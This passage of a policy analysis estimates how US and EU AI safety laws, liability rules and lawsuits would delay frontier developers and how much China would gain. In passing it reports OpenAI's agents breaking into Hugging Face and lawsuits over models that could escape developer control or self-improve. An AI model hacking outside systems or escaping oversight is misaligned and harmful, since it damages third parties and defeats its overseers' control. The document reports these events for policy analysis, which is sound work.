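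| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum EU fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, so the EU gives developers a much stronger financial reason to be careful than US states do.

### Whether training has to wait

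SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which must cover how they review risks before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". Any check that a company promises in its framework therefore becomes legally binding. If Anthropic's framework included its 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, the company could be fined for skipping the wait. By the earlier calculation, such a wait delays research by one to seven days per model.

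However, California doesn't set the length of these checks. A company can shorten one by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore adds delay mainly where a company would otherwise have violated its own framework.

SB 53's transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" a model's release, so an unfinished report could delay the launch. It can't delay training or internal use, because the law counts a model as deployed only when outsiders get access for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Developers usually publish a system card, which describes a new model's tests and behaviour, and the law accepts that card as the report if it contains the required information.

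Incident reports can interrupt work because the engineers who understand an incident are often the ones repairing the damage, and a 72-hour deadline leaves them less time to finish the repair first. But the initial report is short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a brief description, and the developer can amend it later.

Few incidents qualify for reporting under SB 53. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone or meets another part of the definition, such as deception that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

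Across the three state laws, developers must formally meet only one duty before development. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has the same rule. Unlike a licence, the statement doesn't need the regulator's approval. It lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information changes. Missing the filing in New York costs $1,000 a day.

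The Illinois audit takes more work. Auditors check whether the company has followed the law and its own framework. They must see unredacted documents, assess the company's internal controls and explain any material departures from the law's requirements. The company must publish a redacted version of their report within 30 days of receiving it. Research can continue during the audit. A bad result could lead to a fine or embarrassment, but the audit provisions don't give anyone the power to stop a training run.

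In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but it can continue training without waiting for a reply. The EU's testing duties are heavier than anything in the state laws and could delay a European launch. A developer that isn't ready can release the model in the United States first.

### The cost in hours

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared official estimates of compliance work with estimates from chatbots. His main example was a California privacy rule that requires businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information. The state's economists, after talking to people in the industry, estimated that a business would need 120 hours in the first year. When Rinehart asked chatbots to act as compliance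 officers, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250.

Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low. But the chatbots had no records of hours worked, and he did not compare their answers with any company's actual hours. Claude and Grok may agree because they were trained on similar text. Official estimates are also unreliable, in both directions. A federal review that Rinehart cites found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

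The privacy rule could also apply to far more companies than SB 53. Rinehart estimates costs in the billions because the rule could cover as many as 52,326 businesses, while SB 53 covers only the handful of companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

His second example is closer to frontier AI. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models and owners of very large computing clusters report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, which is 333 hours each if all 15 had to report, or 1,000 each if only five did. Estimates from ChatGPT, Grok and Claude for a company's first year were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours, respectively. The highest of these is little more than half of one employee's working year.

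Industry groups told the department that its estimate was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested that reporting could cost a developer between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. The higher figure is about 0.003% of the cost of a $25 billion training run, which is a frontier delay of about 12 minutes by the formula for monetary costs. For a $2.5 billion run, the delay would be about two hours.

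A broader measure of paperwork also implies a short delay. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the legal research group LawAI, cites an estimate that an average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. For a developer with a $5 billion wage bill, that would be $67 million, enough to delay a $25 billion run by about 17 hours.

The companies that have complied with SB 53 since January could provide better evidence by counting the hours they have spent on it. That count would probably overstate the work the law added, because California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Alexander's allowance of 1% of training costs is about 300 times the highest of the reporting estimates, but it also covers testing, complexity and delay. If transparency laws do cause noticeable delay, it must come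 from something other than filling in forms.

Paperwork is a greater burden for a small company, which has fewer people to do it. The state laws use thresholds to reduce this burden. A start-up that trains only models below 10^26 operations has no duties. A developer above that threshold but below $500 million in revenue must publish basic facts about its models and report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules. A well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model but sells nothing would also have no duty to publish a framework, because it falls below the revenue threshold.

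### Costs that the hours leave out

Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws differ. The law firm Skadden describes the Illinois law as part of "an emerging patchwork" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), while Davis Wright Tremaine sees the three states converging on a common model (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). So far the text of the laws supports the second view. Their definitions are nearly identical, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. It can also write one framework detailed enough for New York and use it in all three states.

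If all 50 states passed their own laws, and each took the 333 hours that the Commerce Department estimated for its rule, a developer would need about eight full-time employees to comply. With Claude's estimate, it would need fewer than 30. A company training frontier models could afford either. States would cause far more delay if they made conflicting demands about the models themselves, or if one of them required approval before release. The three states that have acted account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to lawmakers' estimates in Dougherty (2026), a local news report, so a developer would struggle to avoid a strict rule by leaving them.

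A single federal standard would remove this risk. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. California and New York can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its whole law, but only if that rule also required independent audits. Congress could therefore reduce duplication without abolishing the duties. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would save little time, because the duties take few hours.

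Disclosure could also help rivals, including Chinese ones. SB 53 requires developers to disclose a model's languages, intended uses and risk results, but not its design, training methods or weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe the kind of information they removed. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public-records law. A foreign intelligence service could still try to steal them from the state, and the law requires officials to restrict access to the internal-use reports.

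The public summary of training data that the EU requires is closer to what a rival would want, since better data has contributed so much to efficiency. But the summary lists only the main sources, so a competitor would still have to work out how the developer filtered and combined them.

When companies redact evidence, outsiders can't check the claims it supports. Auditors in Illinois will see the full documents, which should make it harder for companies to hide embarrassing facts by calling them trade secrets.

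The laws might also affect what employees write down. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company's lawyers may discourage researchers from recording doubts that could contradict its public claims. Colleagues would then learn about problems later or not at all, which is a form of the coordination friction that worries Krishnan. If this slowed research by 1%, the delay would be almost four days a year, more than 400 times the delay from the most expensive reporting estimate.

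Whether this happens is a guess, and SB 53 partly protects against it. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time does not break the rule. Companies may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, and large developers must give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. The maximum fine, $1 million, is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can owe it. A lawsuit for damages could cost far more, so lawyers might advise the same caution even without SB 53.

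Developers also have to consider how the laws may change. California's legislature dropped independent audits from SB 53 before passing it and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Less than a year after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, Illinois enacted an audit requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, recommends that California prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The amount of work SB 53 creates still depends partly on choices such as how detailed the frameworks must be.

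OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This suggests that eight months of compliance had not been very burdensome, though OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation after the attack.

Regulators have limited power to tighten the rules alone. In California, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's new AI office has more freedom and may add reporting or publication requirements. This could increase the paperwork, but the office's power does not explicitly include imposing waiting periods or requiring approval for releases. Opponents of heavier regulation can therefore support these laws without accepting a licensing system. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls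 mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

### Letting AI do the compliance work

The LawAI paper argues that AI progress will make regulation cheaper, because AI agents could run safety tests, watch for incidents, draft transparency reports, follow changes in the law and answer regulators' questions. If so, an estimate based on today's staff hours would overstate the future cost. Its authors say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI.

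AI agents can't automate everything. Some tests need human participants, and guarding a data centre requires people on site. If a law makes developers wait six months before distributing a model's weights, better agents won't shorten the wait. Automation can lower the cost of most transparency duties, but it does little to shorten pauses and fixed review periods.

The paper also proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. Its example is a law against the unauthorised export of the weights of models that make it much easier for an amateur to engineer a pathogen. Testing for this ability now takes a lot of expert labour. The law would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated system could identify the models the law covered. The system could wrongly flag at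 most 1% of harmless models and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every regulated firm on fair terms and produce a summary that people could review.

A trigger like this protects companies from expensive rules that take effect too early, and gives AI firms a reason to build compliance tools. Governments could go further and presume that a company has complied if it uses an approved tool properly. The company would lose that presumption if it gave the tool misleading information.

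The main danger is that a harmful ability could appear before the tool that detects it, leaving the public without the rule when they most need it. Regulators would also struggle to define and measure how much a tool reduces costs. An AI system used to judge other AI systems would be less reliable if it made the same mistakes as the models it examines, or if developers learned how to fool it.

A trigger would save frontier developers very little time on transparency duties, because a few hundred hours of paperwork already cause almost no delay. It would also postpone the information that these laws are meant to collect, including incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way for policymakers to learn about the risks before they decide on stricter rules. A trigger makes more sense for costly tests, especially if lawmakers want to extend them to smaller companies.

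## Liability for harm

A company that faces only a liability rule can release its model the day training ends, and the rule costs it money only if the model later harms someone. Any delay comes from steps the company, its insurers and its investors take beforehand to avoid that cost.

### One attack under four rules

Suppose a criminal gang tricks a model into finding a flaw in hospitals' billing software and writing a program to exploit it. The hospitals lose $2 billion. Nobody can find the gang, so the hospitals sue the developer, which had spent four weeks testing the model's safeguards but missed this trick.

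Under negligence, the hospitals must prove that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that proper care would have prevented the loss. The hospitals will probably win if any competent tester would have found the trick, but they get nothing if the testing was as thorough as anyone could expect. The developer can also argue that the gang's crime caused the loss, though this argument is weaker if the crime was easy to foresee.

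Under strict liability, the developer pays even if its testing was excellent. The hospitals still have to prove that the model contributed to the loss, and the developer may argue that the gang would have found the flaw anyway.

A safe harbour protects developers that meet conditions listed in a law. If the law gives immunity to any company whose model passes an independent evaluation, and this model passed, the hospitals can't recover anything from the developer.

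Compulsory insurance ensures there is money to pay victims, but a separate rule must determine whether the developer owes it. If the law requires a $1 billion policy and the hospitals win, the insurer pays the first $1 billion and the hospitals must collect the rest from the developer.

### From expected damages to days

Suppose the developer spends $50 billion a year on compute and has a 5% chance each year of causing such an attack. Under strict liability, it should expect to pay $100 million a year, or 0.2% of its compute spending. If compute grows fourfold a year, the formula for monetary costs gives a frontier delay of about half a day. If courts would have found the developer negligent in half of these cases anyway, switching to strict liability adds only $50 million a year to its expected payments and about six hours to the delay.

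| Loss from one attack | Chance per year | Expected damages per year | Share of compute spending | Frontier delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 5% | $100 million | 0.2% | Half a day |
| $20 billion | 5% | $1 billion | 2% | 5 days |
| $100 billion | 5% | $5 billion | 10% | 25 days |
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | 20% | 48 days |

These are averages. A developer without insurance pays no damages in most years and a large sum in one. If it had to take $20 billion out of a single year's compute budget, it would fall more than four months behind, unless investors covered the loss. Insurance replaces that risk with a steady premium, which is higher than the expected damages because it also covers the insurer's costs and profit.

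The last row assumes that the developer can pay $1 trillion. If it has only $200 billion in assets, it goes bankrupt after paying that much, so its expected payments are $2 billion a year and the delay is 10 days. The threat of a larger judgment neither slows the developer further nor makes it more careful.

Lawmakers could require the developer to insure the whole trillion. If no insurer would sell such a policy, the developer would have to stop, and the liability rule would amount to an indefinite pause. So the same risk would cause either a 10-day delay or a complete halt, depending on how much insurance the law requires.

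Insurers may well refuse coverage. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. The company also disclosed that it had promised to cover some losses without a cap, and that insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company said no single insurer may have the capacity. But a complaint that four nonprofits filed against Anthropic and its rivals in November cites an amended version of the warning, and says the entire insurance industry combined may be unable to cover the risk.

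Insurers that do sell cover can set conditions, such as a 30-day outside test before each release. This delays the developer as much as a law requiring the same test would, although the developer can look for another insurer. Investors can also cause delay by asking for a higher return from a company that might lose everything in one lawsuit, because the company then has less money for chips.

### Where liability spurred innovation

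Economists have measured how liability affects innovation in other industries, and found that it can either increase or reduce it. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They measured liability by what each firm spent on liability insurance, and innovation by what it spent on research and development relative to its size. Liability raised this ratio by 15% at the average level of liability costs in their sample, but lowered it at very high levels.

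Their explanation is that firms spend on research to make products safer, until liability costs become so high that they abandon products instead. But the study compares different firms in a single period, so some of the relationship could come from research raising insurance costs. A firm that does a lot of research may sell newer and riskier products, which cost more to insure.

Changes in the law provide a better test. Between 1985 and 2005, many US states capped the damages that patients could win for pain and suffering. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared medical instrument patents across states with and without caps, and report in a summary for the Cato Institute that the caps reduced patenting by about 14%. The drop was much larger in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery, and there was no effect on non-medical measuring instruments. Apparently, doctors who feared lawsuits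 had been buying devices that made mistakes less likely, and the caps weakened that demand.

For AI, this suggests that liability could increase demand for monitoring tools and more reliable agents. Developing them would be innovation, but it would not necessarily bring the next frontier model sooner. A laboratory might even move researchers from capabilities to safety, which would produce more safety work but slow progress at the frontier.

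### Where it chilled innovation

Liability's clearest negative effect on innovation was in medical implants. A leading maker of jaw implants went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer. Large suppliers then began to withdraw from the implant market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily.

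The suppliers' own innovation did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose product to many industries. If medical apps accounted for 1% of its revenue but most of the lawsuits against it, it could forbid customers to use its models for medicine. The app makers would suffer, as the implant makers did, while the developer kept training new models. Liability would then slow a country's adoption of AI more than its progress at the frontier.

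Lawsuits against the makers themselves have a narrower effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical-device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major set of lawsuits over a product, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and the effect disappeared afterward and did not spread to other categories. The firms' patenting did not slow, and the devices they introduced during and after litigation were safer.

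Research therefore seems to have continued while product launches slowed, much as it can under a rule that delays only the release of AI models. But frontier developers sell one general model for many purposes, so it's unclear whether they could confine the damage to one category. Galasso and Luo also mention that litigation can delay safety improvements, because lawyers may advise a firm not to redesign a product during a lawsuit in case the plaintiffs use the change as evidence that the original was defective. An AI company could get the same advice about fixing its safeguards.

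### Light aircraft before and after 1994

People who believe that liability can destroy an industry often cite American light aircraft manufacturing. AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) reports that manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 aircraft in 1979, about 2,500 in 1985 and 1,300 in 1993. Cessna stopped making piston aircraft and Piper went bankrupt. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended most claims against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old. At the signing, Cessna announced that it would resume making piston aircraft.

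The manufacturers' main problem was the number of old aircraft still flying. Ed Bolen, a Senate aide who worked on the law, recalls that manufacturers usually won in court but spent an average of $500,000 per case to prove that a decades-old aircraft had no defect. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) cites a government finding that lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Production rose substantially after the law passed.

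This evidence is weaker than the implant study because it has no comparison group. AIN, which relies mostly on the law's supporters for its account, acknowledges that many factors contributed to the collapse. An encyclopedia entry, *General Aviation Revitalization Act*, cites a Cessna executive's 1997 testimony that the company's liability costs had not fallen. If that is right, Cessna resumed production because it expected future savings.

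The law also changed how people flew. According to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), Helland and Tabarrok later estimated that an aircraft was about 13.6% less likely to have an accident once its maker was no longer liable, largely because owners flew it less and more cautiously. A bank might likewise supervise an AI agent better if the bank had to bear the losses. This argument for limiting developers' liability doesn't apply to the hospitals in the invented case, because they had never used the model.

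An AI company that runs its models on its own computers can withdraw old ones, so it doesn't have to accumulate 40 years of products that can still cause harm. A company that publishes its model's weights can't recall them, so its position is closer to Cessna's.

### Weil's case for paying for near misses

In a 2024 paper, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, set out the best-known plan for using liability against AI catastrophes. He wants courts or legislatures to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, to which strict liability already applies. A victim suing for negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil objects that nobody may yet know a precaution that would make a very capable system safe, and that a court is unlikely to ask whether the company should have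 built the system at all.

Strict liability still can't make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or leaves no functioning courts. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, for near misses, which are incidents that cause limited harm but show that the developer risked a catastrophe. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that condition and also require developers to carry insurance.

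Suppose a developer creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. If the developer has a 10% chance each year of a near miss, it must pay $100 billion per near miss for its expected payment to equal the expected harm. With a compute budget of $50 billion, the delay is about 48 days. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the developer must pay $1 trillion per near miss, which is more than it can pay. A full insurance requirement would probably stop the developer in that case.

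The delay therefore grows with the danger, as Weil intends. A developer that made its models safer would pay less and lose less time, so it would have a reason to find precautions that regulators haven't thought of.

But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. The Constitution also limits punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they would rarely be acceptable at ten or more times the victim's compensation. If a near miss caused $50 million in harm, punitive damages of $100 billion would be 2,000 times as much. The Court has let judges consider the harm that was likely to result as well as the harm that occurred. That could justify a higher ratio, but without new law it probably wouldn't justify one as high as Weil's proposal needs.

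The plan also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, or if companies hide near misses. Incident-reporting rules would help with the second problem. Another objection is that developers would pay for all the harm they risk but receive only part of the benefit, since customers and other researchers gain too. They might then slow down more than is good for society.

### Bills that would widen or narrow liability

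Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises. It would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits. A Chinese company that sold its models there would therefore face the same rule, though victims might struggle to collect damages. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of a broad federal AI law, released in March 2026, contains similar rights to sue.

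Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would create a safe harbour for AI developers. When a doctor, lawyer or other professional used an AI system to serve a client, the developer would generally be immune from claims over the system's errors if it had published information about the model's design and limits. The professional would remain responsible, and a reckless developer would lose the protection. The Act would not protect the developer in the hospital case, because a criminal gang is not a professional serving a client.

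In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress forbid states to penalise developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. If Congress adopted that rule, the developer's expected cost from the gang's attack could fall close to zero under state law. The rule would not cover an attack by the developer's own agents with no criminal user involved.

### Two lawsuits and the remedies they seek

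On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack of that second kind, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability is central to negligence, but Bonta relies on public nuisance, a claim that someone is unreasonably interfering with the health, safety or rights of the public. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

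Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Giving up profits would cost the company money, although it is hard to say how much profit a failed security test produced. The delay from changed practices depends on what the judge orders. Better monitoring of test environments might delay work by a few days, while outside approval before each training run could delay it by months. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

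Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in the same San Francisco court. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Private plaintiffs can't claim damages under California's unfair competition law, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI.

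Advocacy groups want a judge to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control. An order against deployment alone would let research continue, one against self-improvement would restrict internal use of models, and one against all development would be a full pause.

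A company that can afford to pay damages may carry on, but if it ignores an injunction, it is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep raising the penalty until it obeys. A judge can also issue a temporary injunction before the trial. If such an injunction stopped the five companies from training new models for two years while the case and its appeals went on, it would delay them by about two years, compared with half a day from the expected damages in the hospital example. Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, but lawsuits over dangerous products can lead to orders stricter than most approval regimes.

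An order this broad seems unlikely. To grant it, the judge would have to decide that the nonprofits were likely to win and weigh the harm they face against the harm to the companies. The order would also have to define "developing" a model, which people who want to limit capability research already struggle to do. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the request.

Other plaintiffs ask for conditional pauses. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safety guardrails. In his motion, he points out that OpenAI's leaders had themselves called for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the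 motion was still pending in November and that eight other states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) shows that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models before Florida filed its motion, so the motion did not cause the pause. After the filing, OpenAI said that it had paused training until it had better safeguards.

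Companies can also be sued for slowing down. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust case, filed in September, claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed their paying subscribers. If courts accepted that argument, companies that wanted to slow development together would first need Congress to protect them from liability.

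## How much of an American delay becomes a Chinese gain

The delays estimated so far, from half a day for expected damages to a year for a long pause, are delays to American developers. The American lead shrinks by the American delay minus any Chinese delay. Suppose the United States leads by six months and a rule delays its developers by two. The lead falls to four months if Chinese developers are not delayed, or to five if the rule indirectly delays them by one month.

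An American rule can delay Chinese developers because they learn from American models and methods. Suppose a rival only copies the leader and always takes six months to do it. If the leader halts for all of January, the lead drops to five months, because the rival keeps advancing through June by copying work done before the halt. In July the rival has nothing new to copy, so it stands still and the lead returns to six months. A rival that learned nothing from the leader would gain a month in January and keep it. China is somewhere between these extremes.

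### How far behind China is

Most published estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies offer only as a service. This roughly compares the two countries, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a public closed model first reached its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier.

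This lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. By Raschka's method, the lag was then 52 days. An average depends less on the choice of date, and Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index.

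The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for older open-weight models.

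A model can be close behind on one measure and far behind on another. Raschka's index puts Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 95 days behind when it came out. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% in cyber tests by the American and British governments, while top American models averaged 76.2%.

The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train for public tests, or the questions can get into their training data by accident, so a follower may look closer to the leader on those tests than it is.

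The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in "raw capabilities" at four to eight months, which overlaps with Sacks's six to nine. Both figures are judgments about the two countries, whereas the other figures measure released models. Those measurements can understate the American lead, because an American laboratory may have a much better model that it hasn't released. They can also overstate it if they compare only open-weight models, because Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping more of their best models closed, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China.

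### The follower's pace without the leader

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. We can use this estimate to work out how fast China would advance on its own.

A lead of L months means that China has L months of progress to make, measured at the normal pace. If it needs T months to do so while the United States stands still, its pace is

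r = L / T

as a fraction of the normal pace. With L between 4 and 8 and T equal to 12, r is between one third and two thirds. In a month's halt, Chinese developers would therefore make 10 to 20 days of normal progress, and the lead would shrink by that much. The table shows how this changes with other assumptions.

| Lead at the start | Lead lost in a 30-day halt if China needs 9 months to catch up | If it needs 12 months | If it needs 18 months |
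|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 days | 8 days | 5 days |
| 4 months | 13 days | 10 days | 7 days |
| 6 months | 20 days | 15 days | 10 days |
| 8 months | 27 days | 20 days | 13 days |

If catching up takes 12 months, a 30-day halt shortens the lead by about a twelfth, whatever its length. The top row is less reliable because a rival only three months behind would probably need less than a year to catch up.

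The same fraction applies to a slowdown if the part of Chinese progress that depends on the United States slows in proportion. A year at 80% of full speed delays American developers by 2.4 months, so it would shorten their lead by 0.8 to 1.6 months. An expense that delays them by 5 days would shorten it by about two or three days.

The calculation depends most on the one-year figure, which the AI Futures Project gives without showing how it got there. It also assumes that China would advance at a steady pace during the halt, but Chinese developers would probably move quickly at first, while they still had American models and methods to learn from, and slow down later. If they started six months behind and advanced at full speed for three months, then at a third of that speed, they would still catch up after 12 months, but a one-month halt would shorten the American lead by a full month, not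 15 days. Some of that loss could be temporary, as with the pure copier, if Chinese developers ran short of things to copy after the United States resumed work. The estimate of 10 to 20 days is therefore more reliable as an average over a long halt than as a prediction for a short one.

The effect on China also depends on whether the delay is to American research or to American releases. Chinese developers usually have to wait for a model's release before they can copy its answers. Suppose a review postpones every American release by 30 days while research continues inside the laboratories. In an earlier example, a month without extra sales delayed American research by about 5 days. If a third of Chinese progress came from using newly released American models, the review could delay Chinese developers by 10 days, and the American lead would grow by about 5 days. The AI Futures Project's nine-month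 rule would shrink the lead, because it delays American research but not releases.

### What Chinese developers take from American ones

The best-known form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It quotes a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as saying that distillation lets laboratories avoid investing in their own systems for producing data. Anthropic also says Chinese laboratories use American models as tools in their AI research.

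Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped distillation and closed the loopholes through which Chinese companies get American chips. This gives another estimate of China's independent pace. If the lead was six months when Anthropic published the paper in May 2026 and grew to 12 to 24 months over the next 20 months, Chinese developers would be advancing at 10% to 70% of the American pace. The range is very wide, and it applies to developers cut off from American chips as well as from distilling American models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these restrictions, because its Chinese competitor Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5.

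Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gives distillation a smaller role. In his statement to a congressional committee, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026), he says that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress. He points to methods that Chinese laboratories devised to save compute. DeepSeek, for example, reduced the computation and memory that attention requires, and Z.ai adopted the technique. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of a text to one another.

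In the autumn of 2026, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and for about two months Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models. Many people took this as proof that the Chinese laboratories had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world on one index. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) calls the model the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models are all distilled.

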